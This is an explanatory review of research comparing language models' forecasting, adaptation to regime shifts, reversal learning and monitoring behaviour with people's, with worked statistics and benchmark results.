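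The models' forecasts matched people's less closely in spread than in the direction of their bias. The paper measures the gap as the average distance one set of forecasts would have to move to match the other. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the gap was 3.6 units of demand in the stable setting and 17.2 in the unstable one, and for GPT-4o mini it was 5.4 and 45.9. Most of Llama 3.3's gap came from a difference in how widely the forecasts varied. In the unstable setting, however, part of the gap may come from the demand series, since two separately generated random walks can end up at very different levels.

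None of the 11 models was a dedicated reasoning model, but the researchers asked Llama 3.3 to explain its reasoning before forecasting. The paper reports the result inconsistently. The main text lists this experiment among those where reasoning made the match with people worse. In the detailed results, however, the gap with people fell from 19.2 to 12.0 in the unstable setting at the standard temperature, and fell slightly in the stable setting. Neither gap shows whether the forecasts became more accurate.

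The models' training data may also have described the experiment, since Kremer and colleagues published their findings in 2011 and stated the main result in the abstract. The researchers asked the models to forecast well, not to imitate people, so a model that recognised the task could have avoided the bias. The values of α don't suggest that most of the models were reproducing human results from memory. Recognition could still have affected the forecasts, and a task with a different story and unfamiliar numbers would reduce that risk.

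A general tendency to give recent values a fixed weight would account for these results, and for GPT-4o's forecasts of simulated returns, at least as well as habits inherited from humans would. Researchers could test whether a model adapts that weight to the process by repeating Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip experiment with coins whose bias changes often, rarely or never.

Massey and Wu's urn task would test newer models more cleanly than the demand task. It has 12 settings instead of two, and the right answers lie well inside the range of possible answers, so a fixed reaction would be harder to mistake for human-like behaviour. A reasoning model would probably do well if the prompt gave it q and the likelihood ratio, since Filbry and colleagues found that such models come close to exact Bayesian answers when they know all the probabilities. Giving the model only past series from the same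 urns would reveal more, because it would have to work out for itself how noisy the signals are and how often change happens, as forecasters usually do.

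## How quickly models adapt after a change

On the demand task, most models adjusted their forecasts too little when the level of demand was shifting. In other experiments, models' predictions caught up quickly after a sudden change. But models that choose repeatedly between options for a reward can stay with one option long after it has stopped giving rewards. These results come from different models and tasks, so they may not conflict.

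### Predictions that forget old data

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, showed language models 100 observations from a process that changed at the 51st. In one task, a loaded die began to favour a different face. In the other, the numbers came from a bell curve whose average dropped from 2 to −2 while its standard deviation stayed at 1. The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and recorded the probabilities each gave to the next outcome.

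They compared these probabilities with those of a Bayesian forecaster who gradually forgets. Before each update, this forecaster weakens the old belief by raising it to a power γ between 0 and 1:

weakened belief ∝ (old belief)^γ

When γ is 1, the forecaster weights all observations equally. When γ is below 1, each new observation multiplies the weight of every earlier one by γ, as in the formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips. If γ is 0.9, the latest observation has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights add up to 10, so the forecaster has a memory of about 10 observations.

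A short memory speeds up adaptation but makes every estimate noisier. The average of n independent observations has a typical error of 1/√n standard deviations, which keeps shrinking as the data accumulate. With forgetting, the typical error never falls below

√((1 − γ) / (1 + γ))

standard deviations, however long the sequence. The table shows what this means for different values of γ.

| γ | Memory (observations) | Smallest typical error (standard deviations) | Observations needed to absorb 90% of a change |
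|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07 | 230 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.58 | 4 |

A forecaster who forgets nothing and has seen 50 observations before the change will absorb only half of it over the next 50.

The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and lower for instruction-tuned versions than for base models. For the same three model families, Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip estimates correspond to memories of about two to eight flips.

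Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models update in a principled way and simply discount old evidence. They split the error into two parts: the gap between the model and the best-fitting forecaster that discounts old evidence, and the gap between that forecaster and the true process. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total. But the second part is bound to be large in this experiment, because no forecaster can predict the change. Someone who predicts an average of 2 just as it drops to −2 is badly wrong, however sensibly they have used the data. The first part can therefore be a small share of the total even if the model doesn't fit the forecaster closely.

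The fit also can't distinguish a model that forgets at a constant rate from one that forgets faster after a surprise. Fitting γ separately before and after the change would help, because a constant rate should give the same γ in both fits.

### A switch from 300 to 700

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Llama-3.2-1B a much longer sequence. The first 1,000 numbers averaged 300 and the rest averaged 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. The model treats every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token, so its next-token probabilities form a complete forecast, with an average and a spread.

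After the switch, the forecast's average moved quickly to 700. The spread first widened and then took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. (That is 150 numbers if the count includes the commas between them.)

Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an "ideal observer" who assumes that the process never changes. This observer pools all the numbers, so 100 numbers after the switch its forecast is

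(1,000 × 300 + 100 × 700) / 1,100 ≈ 336

Even after 1,000 new numbers, the observer has only reached 500. Llama was much faster, which was possible only because the observer's assumption was false.

An observer that allows for change is a fairer benchmark. Suppose it knows the standard deviation, gives each new number a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a new regime, and thinks the new average could be anywhere from 0 to 999. A single 700 is so unusual under the old regime that it raises the probability of a change to about 43%, and a second 700 raises it above 99%. From then on, the observer can ignore the old numbers, and after 25 new ones its estimate of the average will typically be off by 20. If the standard deviation may have changed too, the observer can estimate it to within about 10% from 50 new numbers.

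Llama seems to adapt slowly by this standard, at least in the spread of its predictions. It needed about 100 numbers to learn the distribution at the start of a sequence, but at least 150 to learn the new one after the switch, so the old data seem to have slowed it down.

The paper describes the widened spread as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but simple forgetting would also produce it. If a forecast puts a weight w on the old numbers and the rest on the new ones, its spread is

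√(100² + 400² × w(1 − w))

When w is 5%, the average is 680, which is nearly right, but the spread is 133, a third too wide.

In a further experiment, the numbers alternated between the two regimes every 1,000 numbers, and the model responded faster to later switches than to earlier ones. This suggests more than forgetting at a fixed rate. The model may have learned that switches happen, or it may have copied from the earlier stretch of numbers around 700. Switching to an average it hadn't yet seen, such as 500, would help separate these explanations.

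### Choices that survive losses

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 on a reversal-learning task, in which the better of two options changes without notice. In each of 250 rounds, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 coins. Either one planet paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, or both paid out 50% of the time. The instructions said that the better planet might change several times. Each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their results.

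The odds changed once at least seven of the last ten choices were for the target planet, or after 16 rounds if that hadn't happened. The three sets of odds followed a predetermined order in the fixed version, while each next set was random in the random version.

All three models stayed with a planet after a win more than 93% of the time, but seldom switched after a loss. The table shows how many times a player chose the worse planet after each change, converted from the paper's measure of lost earnings.

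| Player | Version | Switched after a loss | Worse choices per change | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 4% | 13.5 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 4% | 7.7 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 24% | 6.7 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21% | 5.3 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24% | 7.7 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 21% | 6.2 | 131 |
| People | Separate data | 50% | 5.9 | 137 |

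The two planets' chances of a win always add up to 100%, so someone who picked at random would win 125 of the 250 rounds on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than that in both versions, and GPT-5.2 did worse in the fixed version. This is possible because the odds change soon after a player finds the better planet, while a player who is wrong may have to wait 16 rounds for them to change.

Staying after a single loss can be the right choice, though. Suppose a player is 90% sure of having the better planet and ignores the possibility of equal odds. A loss is four times as likely from the worse planet, so the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4, and the player should still be 69% sure. After a second loss, confidence falls to 36%, and the player should switch. Gemini-3-Flash switched after losses less than half as often as people did, yet in the random version it chose the worse planet slightly less often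 than they did. DeepSeek-V3.2's 4% switch rate after losses is much harder to justify.

The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 kept choosing the previously better planet for an average of 20 rounds in the fixed version and 27 in the random one. But the odds never stayed the same for more than 16 rounds, so these averages must include rounds after later changes, some of which could have made the old planet better again. The averages show that the model rarely switched, but they overstate how long it took to react to a single change.

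Training a model on human choices doesn't seem to guarantee that it will switch options as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a reversal task in which the better of two options changed after 50 rounds. On average, Centaur moved away from the previously better option only weakly, and in some runs it made the same choice throughout.

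### Card sorting, where one error is conclusive

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one is the rule. The only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect", and after a run of correct answers the rule changes without warning. A player who keeps following the old rule makes what psychologists call a perseverative error.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave 120 people and five models 64 rounds of the test. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. Most errors were perseverative for every model except DeepSeek-R1, whereas most of people's errors were not.

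This pattern doesn't mean the models were stuck on the old rule. When the rule changes, even a perfect player makes one perseverative error, because it has no way yet to know about the change. The player then has two rules left to try and picks the wrong one half the time. Perfect play therefore produces about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors, and we expect models that play almost perfectly to come close to that ratio.

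*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the models' ability. Every model tested was substantially less accurate than people, and perseverative errors didn't become less common the longer a new rule had been in effect. The choice of models and the wording of the test may explain some of the disagreement.

The newest of these comparisons, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), suggests that format matters too. It tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best models matched or exceeded people when the cards were described in text, though the study tested only 11 people. Weaker models struggled when the cards were shown as pictures, and most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. Automatic notes on the current rule and recent feedback seemed to help, but the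 improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

In card sorting, a single "incorrect" rules out the current rule, whereas a loss in the planet game may just be bad luck. Good performance at card sorting therefore shows that a model can drop a rule after clear evidence against it, but not that it can judge when repeated losses are probably more than bad luck.

### People switch after surprises

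People sometimes switch options after an unusual result, even when it favoured the option they had chosen. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tested for this in 110 people and two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and took away 10 points otherwise. After every choice, players saw the results of both options.

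After choosing A, people switched to B 58% of the time when they saw B lose 10 points, but only 48% of the time when they saw it gain a point. The models showed no such effect. Depending on the model and the prompt format, between 78% and 91% of their choices matched a rule of picking whichever option had just yielded more points, compared with 67% of people's choices.

The payoffs in these tasks never changed, so switching after a surprise had no benefit. Switching could help in a changing environment, where a rare result can be the first sign that the payoffs have changed. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models may lack the effect because they have no expectations to violate. That is hard to reconcile with the number experiments, in which a language model's probabilities form a detailed expectation of the next value. The models may have expectations that don't affect their choices in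 this way.

These results also suggest that models' choices are not always slow to change. When both payoffs were shown, choices shifted with almost every result. In the planet game, where players saw only their own result, the models' choices hardly changed after losses.

### Whether the form of the answer explains the difference

Researchers measured predictions by reading the model's probabilities, and choices by letting it answer. A probability can change a lot without changing the answer. In the example above, confidence in the planet fell from 90% to 69% after one loss, but a player who always picks the likelier planet would have picked it again.

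Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model that illustrates this. It gives each planet a value between −1 and 1, and moves the chosen planet's value part of the way towards 1 after a win or −1 after a loss. The probability of choosing planet E over planet V is then

1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of E − value of V)))

where a large β means that the player nearly always takes the option with the higher value. In the fixed version, Gemini-3-Flash's behaviour fitted a β of 7.4, and values moved about a quarter of the way after both wins and losses. If E's value is 0.6 and V's is 0, a loss lowers E's value to 0.18, but the probability of choosing E falls only from 99% to 80%. Its reluctance to switch could therefore come from how it turns values into choices, with no failure to learn from losses.

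DeepSeek-V3.2 is different. Its values moved only about 3% of the way after a loss, so in this model it barely learned from losing. (These numbers summarise behaviour and don't show that the network stores such values.)

There is also evidence that a model can have the right information and act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. The researchers also decoded the model's apparent location from its internal activity and inferred from its moves which locations it preferred. By their measure, the model's actions fitted this location and these preferences better after written reasoning than before it. But the maze never changed during play, so the experiment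 shows only that such a gap can exist.

Nobody appears to have asked the same model for both a prediction and a choice after the same regime shift. The probabilities of "E" and "V" in the planet game wouldn't supply the prediction, because they measure how likely the model is to choose each planet, not how likely it thinks each planet is to give a reward.

### Whether a model's own past choices hold it back

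When the process changes in a prediction task, new values enter the prompt regardless of what the model predicts. In a choice task, the prompt includes the model's own earlier choices. If the model has chosen E 20 times, the prompt contains those 20 choices, and each further E extends the pattern. A tendency to copy from the context would therefore speed up adaptation in prediction tasks and slow it down in choice tasks.

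The card-sorting results are compatible with this. The correct card changes from round to round even while the rule stays the same, so copying earlier answers is not the same as following the old rule.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) provides more direct evidence from eight small models, each with at most 1.7 billion weights, that played Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. When the prompt included a failed move and a message saying it had failed, the probability of each token of that move rose about fourfold on average. Almost all the increase came from having the move's wording in the prompt.

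Four of the eight models clearly showed the effect, and one clearly showed the opposite. The effect applied to illegal moves but not to legal moves that lost the game. The record mainly raised the probability of moves the model would not otherwise have made. Moves it was already likely to make became less likely, though it still repeated 38% of them when it always took the most probable token. Repeating these likely moves is closer to the case of a model that keeps choosing its favourite planet.

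*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma2 models had a related tendency to repeat the most frequent action in the prompt, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version avoided this but still settled too quickly on the best action it had tried.

Removing the history would test the explanation directly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) did this with agents that search for promising molecules, so they could learn from past results only through a statistical tool. Their behaviour then more closely matched their stated intention to explore, but their performance didn't clearly improve. The study didn't include a regime shift. A cleaner test would give a model in the planet game a history of someone else's choices and see whether it switched sooner.

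### What instructions do

In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) tested the effect of instructions by comparing the same four models with and without a rule in the prompt. In each round, the models chose to play rock-paper-scissors against either Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, choosing the easier opponent gave a 70% chance of winning, and for the next 40 the opponents swapped roles. The rule described the opponent who was easier at first, for example "Sam is not very good at this game".

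All four models adapted less to the swap when given the rule. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted at all, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 were more flexible. Extended reasoning had limited and inconsistent effects. Giving the rule some weight is reasonable, since it is information about Sam, but a long run of losses should eventually outweigh it. People also adapt less to changes when someone has given them a rule, according to the paper.

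Such a rule can't explain the planet game, where the instructions warned of changes. But instructions can speed up adaptation. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at any time, and the test changed the working group without notice. The score was the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. When the prompt told agents to reuse the last successful tool and switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models barely improved.

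Despite its low initial score, GPT-5.5 usually called the working tools, along with others, and completed most tasks, so it was not stuck. It also scored about the same when the working group returned to an earlier one (0.27) as when it stayed the same (0.28). DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.41 and 0.82 in these two cases, so the change itself lowered its score. Since one added instruction made such a difference, at least some of the failure to switch in capable models comes from their default strategy, not from an inability to notice failures.

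### Rewards, plain data and the missing experiment

The last possible explanation is the reward. A sequence of numbers contains no gains or losses, whereas a model in the planet game might treat wins as evidence and losses as bad luck. DeepSeek-V3.2 almost entirely ignored losses, which fits this explanation, since the planets' odds are mirror images and a loss is as informative as a win. The models Horowitz and Plonsky tested reacted strongly to losses, but they could see what the other option had paid. This suggests that not seeing the other option's payoff may matter more than the reward, although the two studies used different models and payoffs.

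Another complication is that the prediction experiments used small open-weight models, while the planet game used much larger chat models. Instruction tuning alone is unlikely to explain the slow switching, because tuned models discounted old data faster than base models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would show a model the results from both planets before and after a regime shift, then ask it either to predict which planet will pay next or to choose one. They could run each version with and without a record of the model's own choices, and describe the results either as coins won and lost or as plain symbols. If the model adapted more slowly only when it saw its own past choices, copying them would be the likely cause. If its choices lagged behind its predictions even without that record, the cause would be how it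 turns expectations into actions.

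## Language models as forecasters

How much a biased reading of a sequence harms a forecast depends on the size of the bias and on how predictable the series is. For a one-step forecast of an AR(1) process, a forecaster with an implied persistence of ρ̂ instead of ρ has a higher average squared error than the best possible forecaster, by the fraction

(ρ̂ − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²)

With the implied persistence that Afrouzi and colleagues measured in people, the increase is 20% when ρ is 0, 10% when it is 0.6 and 3% when it is 0.8. Differences of this size are hard to see in the noise, but they can still be expensive for someone who acts on the forecast. If share returns are independent, an investor who keeps buying last week's best-performing shares pays trading costs without raising the expected return.

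The experiments on coin flips and AR(1) series are most relevant to forecasts made from numbers alone. Other forecasts combine numbers with written context, such as a planned sale, or concern news events, such as an election. A model could do well at these even if it extrapolates trends badly, because it can use knowledge that isn't in the sequence.

### Forecasts from numbers alone

On one snapshot of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, three time-series foundation models had lower errors than every statistical and neural baseline listed in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), though they had not been trained on the series they forecast. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites other benchmarks, in which such models did not beat carefully tuned models built for the task and did worse than statistical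 methods on irregular series.

Researchers disagree about whether including a language model improves forecasts. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues of three leading forecasting systems that each contained a language model. Replacing the language model's weights with random ones did not affect accuracy. *The Illusion of Replacement* reports that removing the language model left the forecasts at least as accurate and required much less computation.

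The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) contrasts this with a larger re-evaluation that found a benefit from the language model and attributed the earlier result to the limited scale of the tests. The survey describes the evidence as mixed and notes that removing the language model is a fair test only if the data, preprocessing and tuning effort stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses this kind of design, comparing pretrained weights, random weights and no language model in otherwise unchanged systems.

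These systems use a language model as one part of a network trained to forecast. The 2024 result suggests that those networks gained little from what the language model had learned from text. It doesn't show how well a current model forecasts when someone just gives it a list of numbers and asks what comes next.

Alexander Denev of the forecasting firm Turnleaf Analytics describes tests of inflation forecasting in *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, published after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. He says that ChatGPT-like tools and time-series models from Google and Amazon made very large errors compared with his firm's simpler models. He gives no figures, and his firm sells forecasts, so this is weak evidence. He thinks the large models did badly because they learned from old data and are slow to adapt when markets change. That may be true of their weights, but in the experiments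 by Zhang, Yang and Wang, small language models adapted quickly to new numbers in the prompt.

### Numbers with written context

Language models have a clearer advantage when the forecast depends on information outside the series. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts that must account for an intervention, and it supplies the future values of related variables. The frontier language models were the strongest forecasters tested. They beat time-series foundation models designed to use such variables, even when the future values were unlike any in the history.

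*LoFT-LLM* (2025) describes a system in which a language model corrects a numerical forecast. Removing the language model substantially reduced accuracy, particularly on investment fund data, where web-page visits and interest rates were informative.

But context helps only if the forecaster knows how it affects the number. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal* before betting on the American stock market. They were right 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money. One difficulty is that the same news can push prices either way. A strong jobs report may raise share prices in a weak economy but lower them when investors fear higher interest rates.

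### Forecasting events

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions such as who will win an election. The evidence comes mainly from two contests. In one, ForecastBench, entrants give probabilities for "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms, and "dataset" questions, generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record.

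The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to account for the time since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are therefore being compared with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, but live contests give similar results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, though the four best individual forecasters were still human. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

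A no-change forecast is also possible for events. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price and could repeat it. Dominus (2026) compared the benchmark's forecasters with this rule in August. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably did better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

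The dataset questions are the most relevant to how models read trends, and AI systems had already matched superforecasters on them in May. The competing systems can search for data, look up how often similar changes happened before and combine several models, so their scores don't show how a single model would continue a sequence with no other information. The systems could also match people while sharing a bias with them. A more direct test would select the questions where a series had just risen or fallen sharply, then check whether the forecasts went too far in the same direction.

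Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers the contest on traditional questions essentially over. He thinks the open problem is how far the success carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

### Backtests and remembered outcomes

In a backtest, a model makes forecasts for past dates, and researchers compare them with what happened. The outcomes may be in a language model's training data, so researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether this instruction works.

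Three open models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) received the latest American figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, and were asked for a forecast one year ahead. One prompt gave the real date, such as 15 May 2005, and told the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures provided. The other prompt kept the same figures and cutoff but gave the date as 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would use no specific knowledge of the economy at either date, so its two sets of forecasts should be similar.

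Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models failed the test for all three variables. A clear difference on a single date is enough to fail, but the forecasts differed visibly on many dates, especially around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures from November 2008 and the real date, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than with the 2030 date, usually because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation.

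A second test moved the cutoff to the forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest. The models failed again, though here the real date also gives them legitimate knowledge of recent events. But in one answer, Qwen3 supported an August 2008 inflation forecast by citing the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

The tests don't measure how much accuracy the models gained from memory. Models might also react to the date itself, so Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts with different future dates, up to 2035, where no model could remember the outcome. These forecasts also differed, but in most cases much less than the forecasts with real and fake dates did.

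This kind of contamination could easily conceal extrapolation bias. A model that extends trends makes its worst errors when a trend breaks, but it is most likely to have memorized the most famous breaks. It could therefore score well in a backtest that includes 2008 and 2020 and still fail to predict the next crisis.

In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) gave models a date about a year before a real takeover became public and asked which firms a company might want to buy. Strengthening an internal signal linked to awareness of time made the models considerably less likely to draw on later knowledge, but Merchant and Levy don't consider this a complete solution. It is safer to ask about outcomes that nobody knows yet, which is how ForecastBench avoids contamination, according to Epoch AI.

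### Mistakes that many users share

Averaging several forecasts cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent. If each model's error has a variance of s² and any two errors have a correlation of r, the average of N forecasts has an error variance of

r × s² + (1 − r) × s² / N

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated this floor, the variance that remains however many models are averaged, for seven language models that traded in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each model's order that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared what was left. This remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Averaged over ten such models, the remainder would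 have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the models were independent.

The correlation was higher among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Users may therefore gain less than they expect from switching providers. However, the remainder includes responses to price trends and analysts' views, some of which may be sensible, so it isn't purely error. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest.

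Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for an asset whose value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were language models that saw a noisy signal of the value, and the others bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the value when more of the traders were models. When all of them were models, the average gap between price and value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

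The result reversed when every model received the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and told the models to trade on a lower estimate. The average gap rose to five to seven times the gap in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

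The models received a signal of the value, so they did not have to detect the two changes from past prices. The experiment therefore concerns shared information and doesn't show that models misread trends together. But the same arithmetic applies to any habit the models share. Chen and colleagues found that models from different companies gave similar forecasts when given the same stock returns. If many investors relied on such forecasts, their trades could reinforce a trend instead of cancelling out.

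### How people read a run of AI successes

A user's own reading of a sequence can add to the model's bias. In a preregistered experiment with 900 people, Herold and colleagues used records of eight share-price predictions. The AI group counted on the next prediction 56 percentage points more often when five or six of the eight had succeeded than when two or three had. The difference was 61 points for a human forecaster and 30 for dice.

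This doesn't mean people greatly overestimated the model. They gave yes-or-no answers and could earn money for being right, so someone whose estimate rose from 49% to 51% should have switched from no to yes. The experiment also found no general hot-hand belief about AI.

A good short record is still poor evidence of skill when a user has many models to choose from. A model that guesses at random has a 14% chance of at least six successes in eight predictions. Among 20 such independent models, the chance that at least one does so is about 96%. A changing market adds another problem. A model that follows trends will often be right while a trend lasts, so its record may look best, and users may trust it most, just before the trend ends.

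### Working practice

If the process is known, the prompt should state it, including its numerical values. Reasoning models did well in Filbry and colleagues' tests when they had all the relevant probabilities. But the large models that Bini and colleagues tested became more biased when they were given the AR(1) formula without the value of ρ.

Any forecast should also beat a trivial one. For a series close to a random walk, the trivial forecast repeats the last value. For a seasonal series, a better baseline repeats the value from the same time yesterday or last week. *TS-RSI* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) reports average squared errors for both rules, for a simple statistical model, and for such a model corrected with a program written by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The statistical model in the table uses a daily or weekly cycle, whichever works better on a separate part of the data.

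| Series | Repeat last value | Repeat last day or week | Statistical model | With model-written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 1.612 | 0.231 | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| Solar power | 1.451 | 0.341 | 0.248 | 0.233 |
| Road traffic (one of several sets) | 0.603 | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| Weather | 0.352 | 0.371 | 0.293 | 0.340 |

A forecaster could easily do better on electricity use than repeating the last value and still do much worse than repeating last week's figures. On weather, repeating the last value worked better than repeating last week's figures.

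Having the language model write and run a statistical model is generally safer than asking it for numbers, because the program estimates the weight on recent values from the data. Miao and colleagues' study compared such programs with a weak baseline on three sets of road-traffic data. The programs reduced error by 14–27% compared with a statistical model that used a daily cycle, but traffic follows a weekly cycle, and switching the statistical model to a weekly cycle reduced its error by 16–43%.

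When Miao and colleagues asked DeepSeek directly which cycle length to use, it put one day first for all 12 datasets. After seeing the error from that choice, it tried a week next in 30 of 36 runs. Its first guess was often wrong, but it responded well to evidence. When two choices were wrong at once, however, its search did worse than a random one.

Ten rounds of asking for a better program reduced the error by a median of only 0.8%, and the gains tended to look larger than they were on the data used to choose between programs. Users should therefore set aside some data for a final test and not use it to choose a program. The false alarms from Liu's agents are another reason to do so.

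Ranges need scoring as well as point forecasts. GPT-4o's ranges for share returns, for example, were too narrow. Counting how often a range contains the outcome is a useful check, but a forecaster can pass it by mixing very wide ranges with very narrow ones. Quantile loss avoids this by scoring each end of the range separately. For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the loss is

0.9 × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher

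0.1 × (forecast − outcome) if it is lower

A forecast of 100 receives a penalty of 18 points if the outcome is 120 and 2 points if it is 80. A forecaster minimizes the average penalty by giving a number that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. The GIFT-Eval comparison uses a measure of this type.

When written context matters, a language model can adjust a statistical forecast instead of replacing it. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the travel company Trip.com. The agent can raise, lower or cap the forecast over a range of dates, or replace its values on particular days. It can't alter past data or the original forecast, and the system records every change.

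One test of the agent used daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route around the Spring Festival of 2026. TimesFM's original forecast was wrong by an average of 857 during the holiday, because it extended sales at their pre-holiday level. The agent looked up sales around the same festival in earlier years and made two changes to the forecast, which reduced the average error to 102. Prophet, a statistical model that had the holiday dates, was wrong by 507.

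This is a large improvement, but it comes from one route and one holiday, and the comparison leaves out the simple rule of copying last year's holiday pattern. The restrictions don't limit the size of a change, so a model that gives recent news too much weight could still move the forecast too far, though a user could add a limit. The system keeps the original forecast, so the user can later check whether the agent's changes improved it.

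## Language models as aids in monitoring

Monitoring means watching a stream of readings for a change that calls for action. The readings may be satellite sensor data, a hospital patient's measurements, weekly disease counts, bond market data or server metrics. A forecast can be useful even if it is slightly wrong every day, but monitoring requires repeated decisions about whether to interrupt someone.

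A detector can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, miss a real change, or detect it too late. Most detectors calculate a score for how unusual the latest readings are and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, but the score takes longer to reach the threshold after a real change, and may never reach it if the change is small or brief. Reducing all three errors at once requires better data or a better score.

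### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 window (a short stretch of readings) in 1,000 contains a real change. A detector catches 90% of the changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the quiet windows. In 100,000 windows there are 100 real changes, and the detector catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 windows produce 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

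To make half of the alarms right without missing more changes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) note in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* that NEWS2, a score based on vital signs and widely used in hospitals, raises many false alarms, which contribute to alert fatigue among staff. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review in which staff had to follow up 7.1 alerts for each real case with traditional scores and 4.9 with statistical models.

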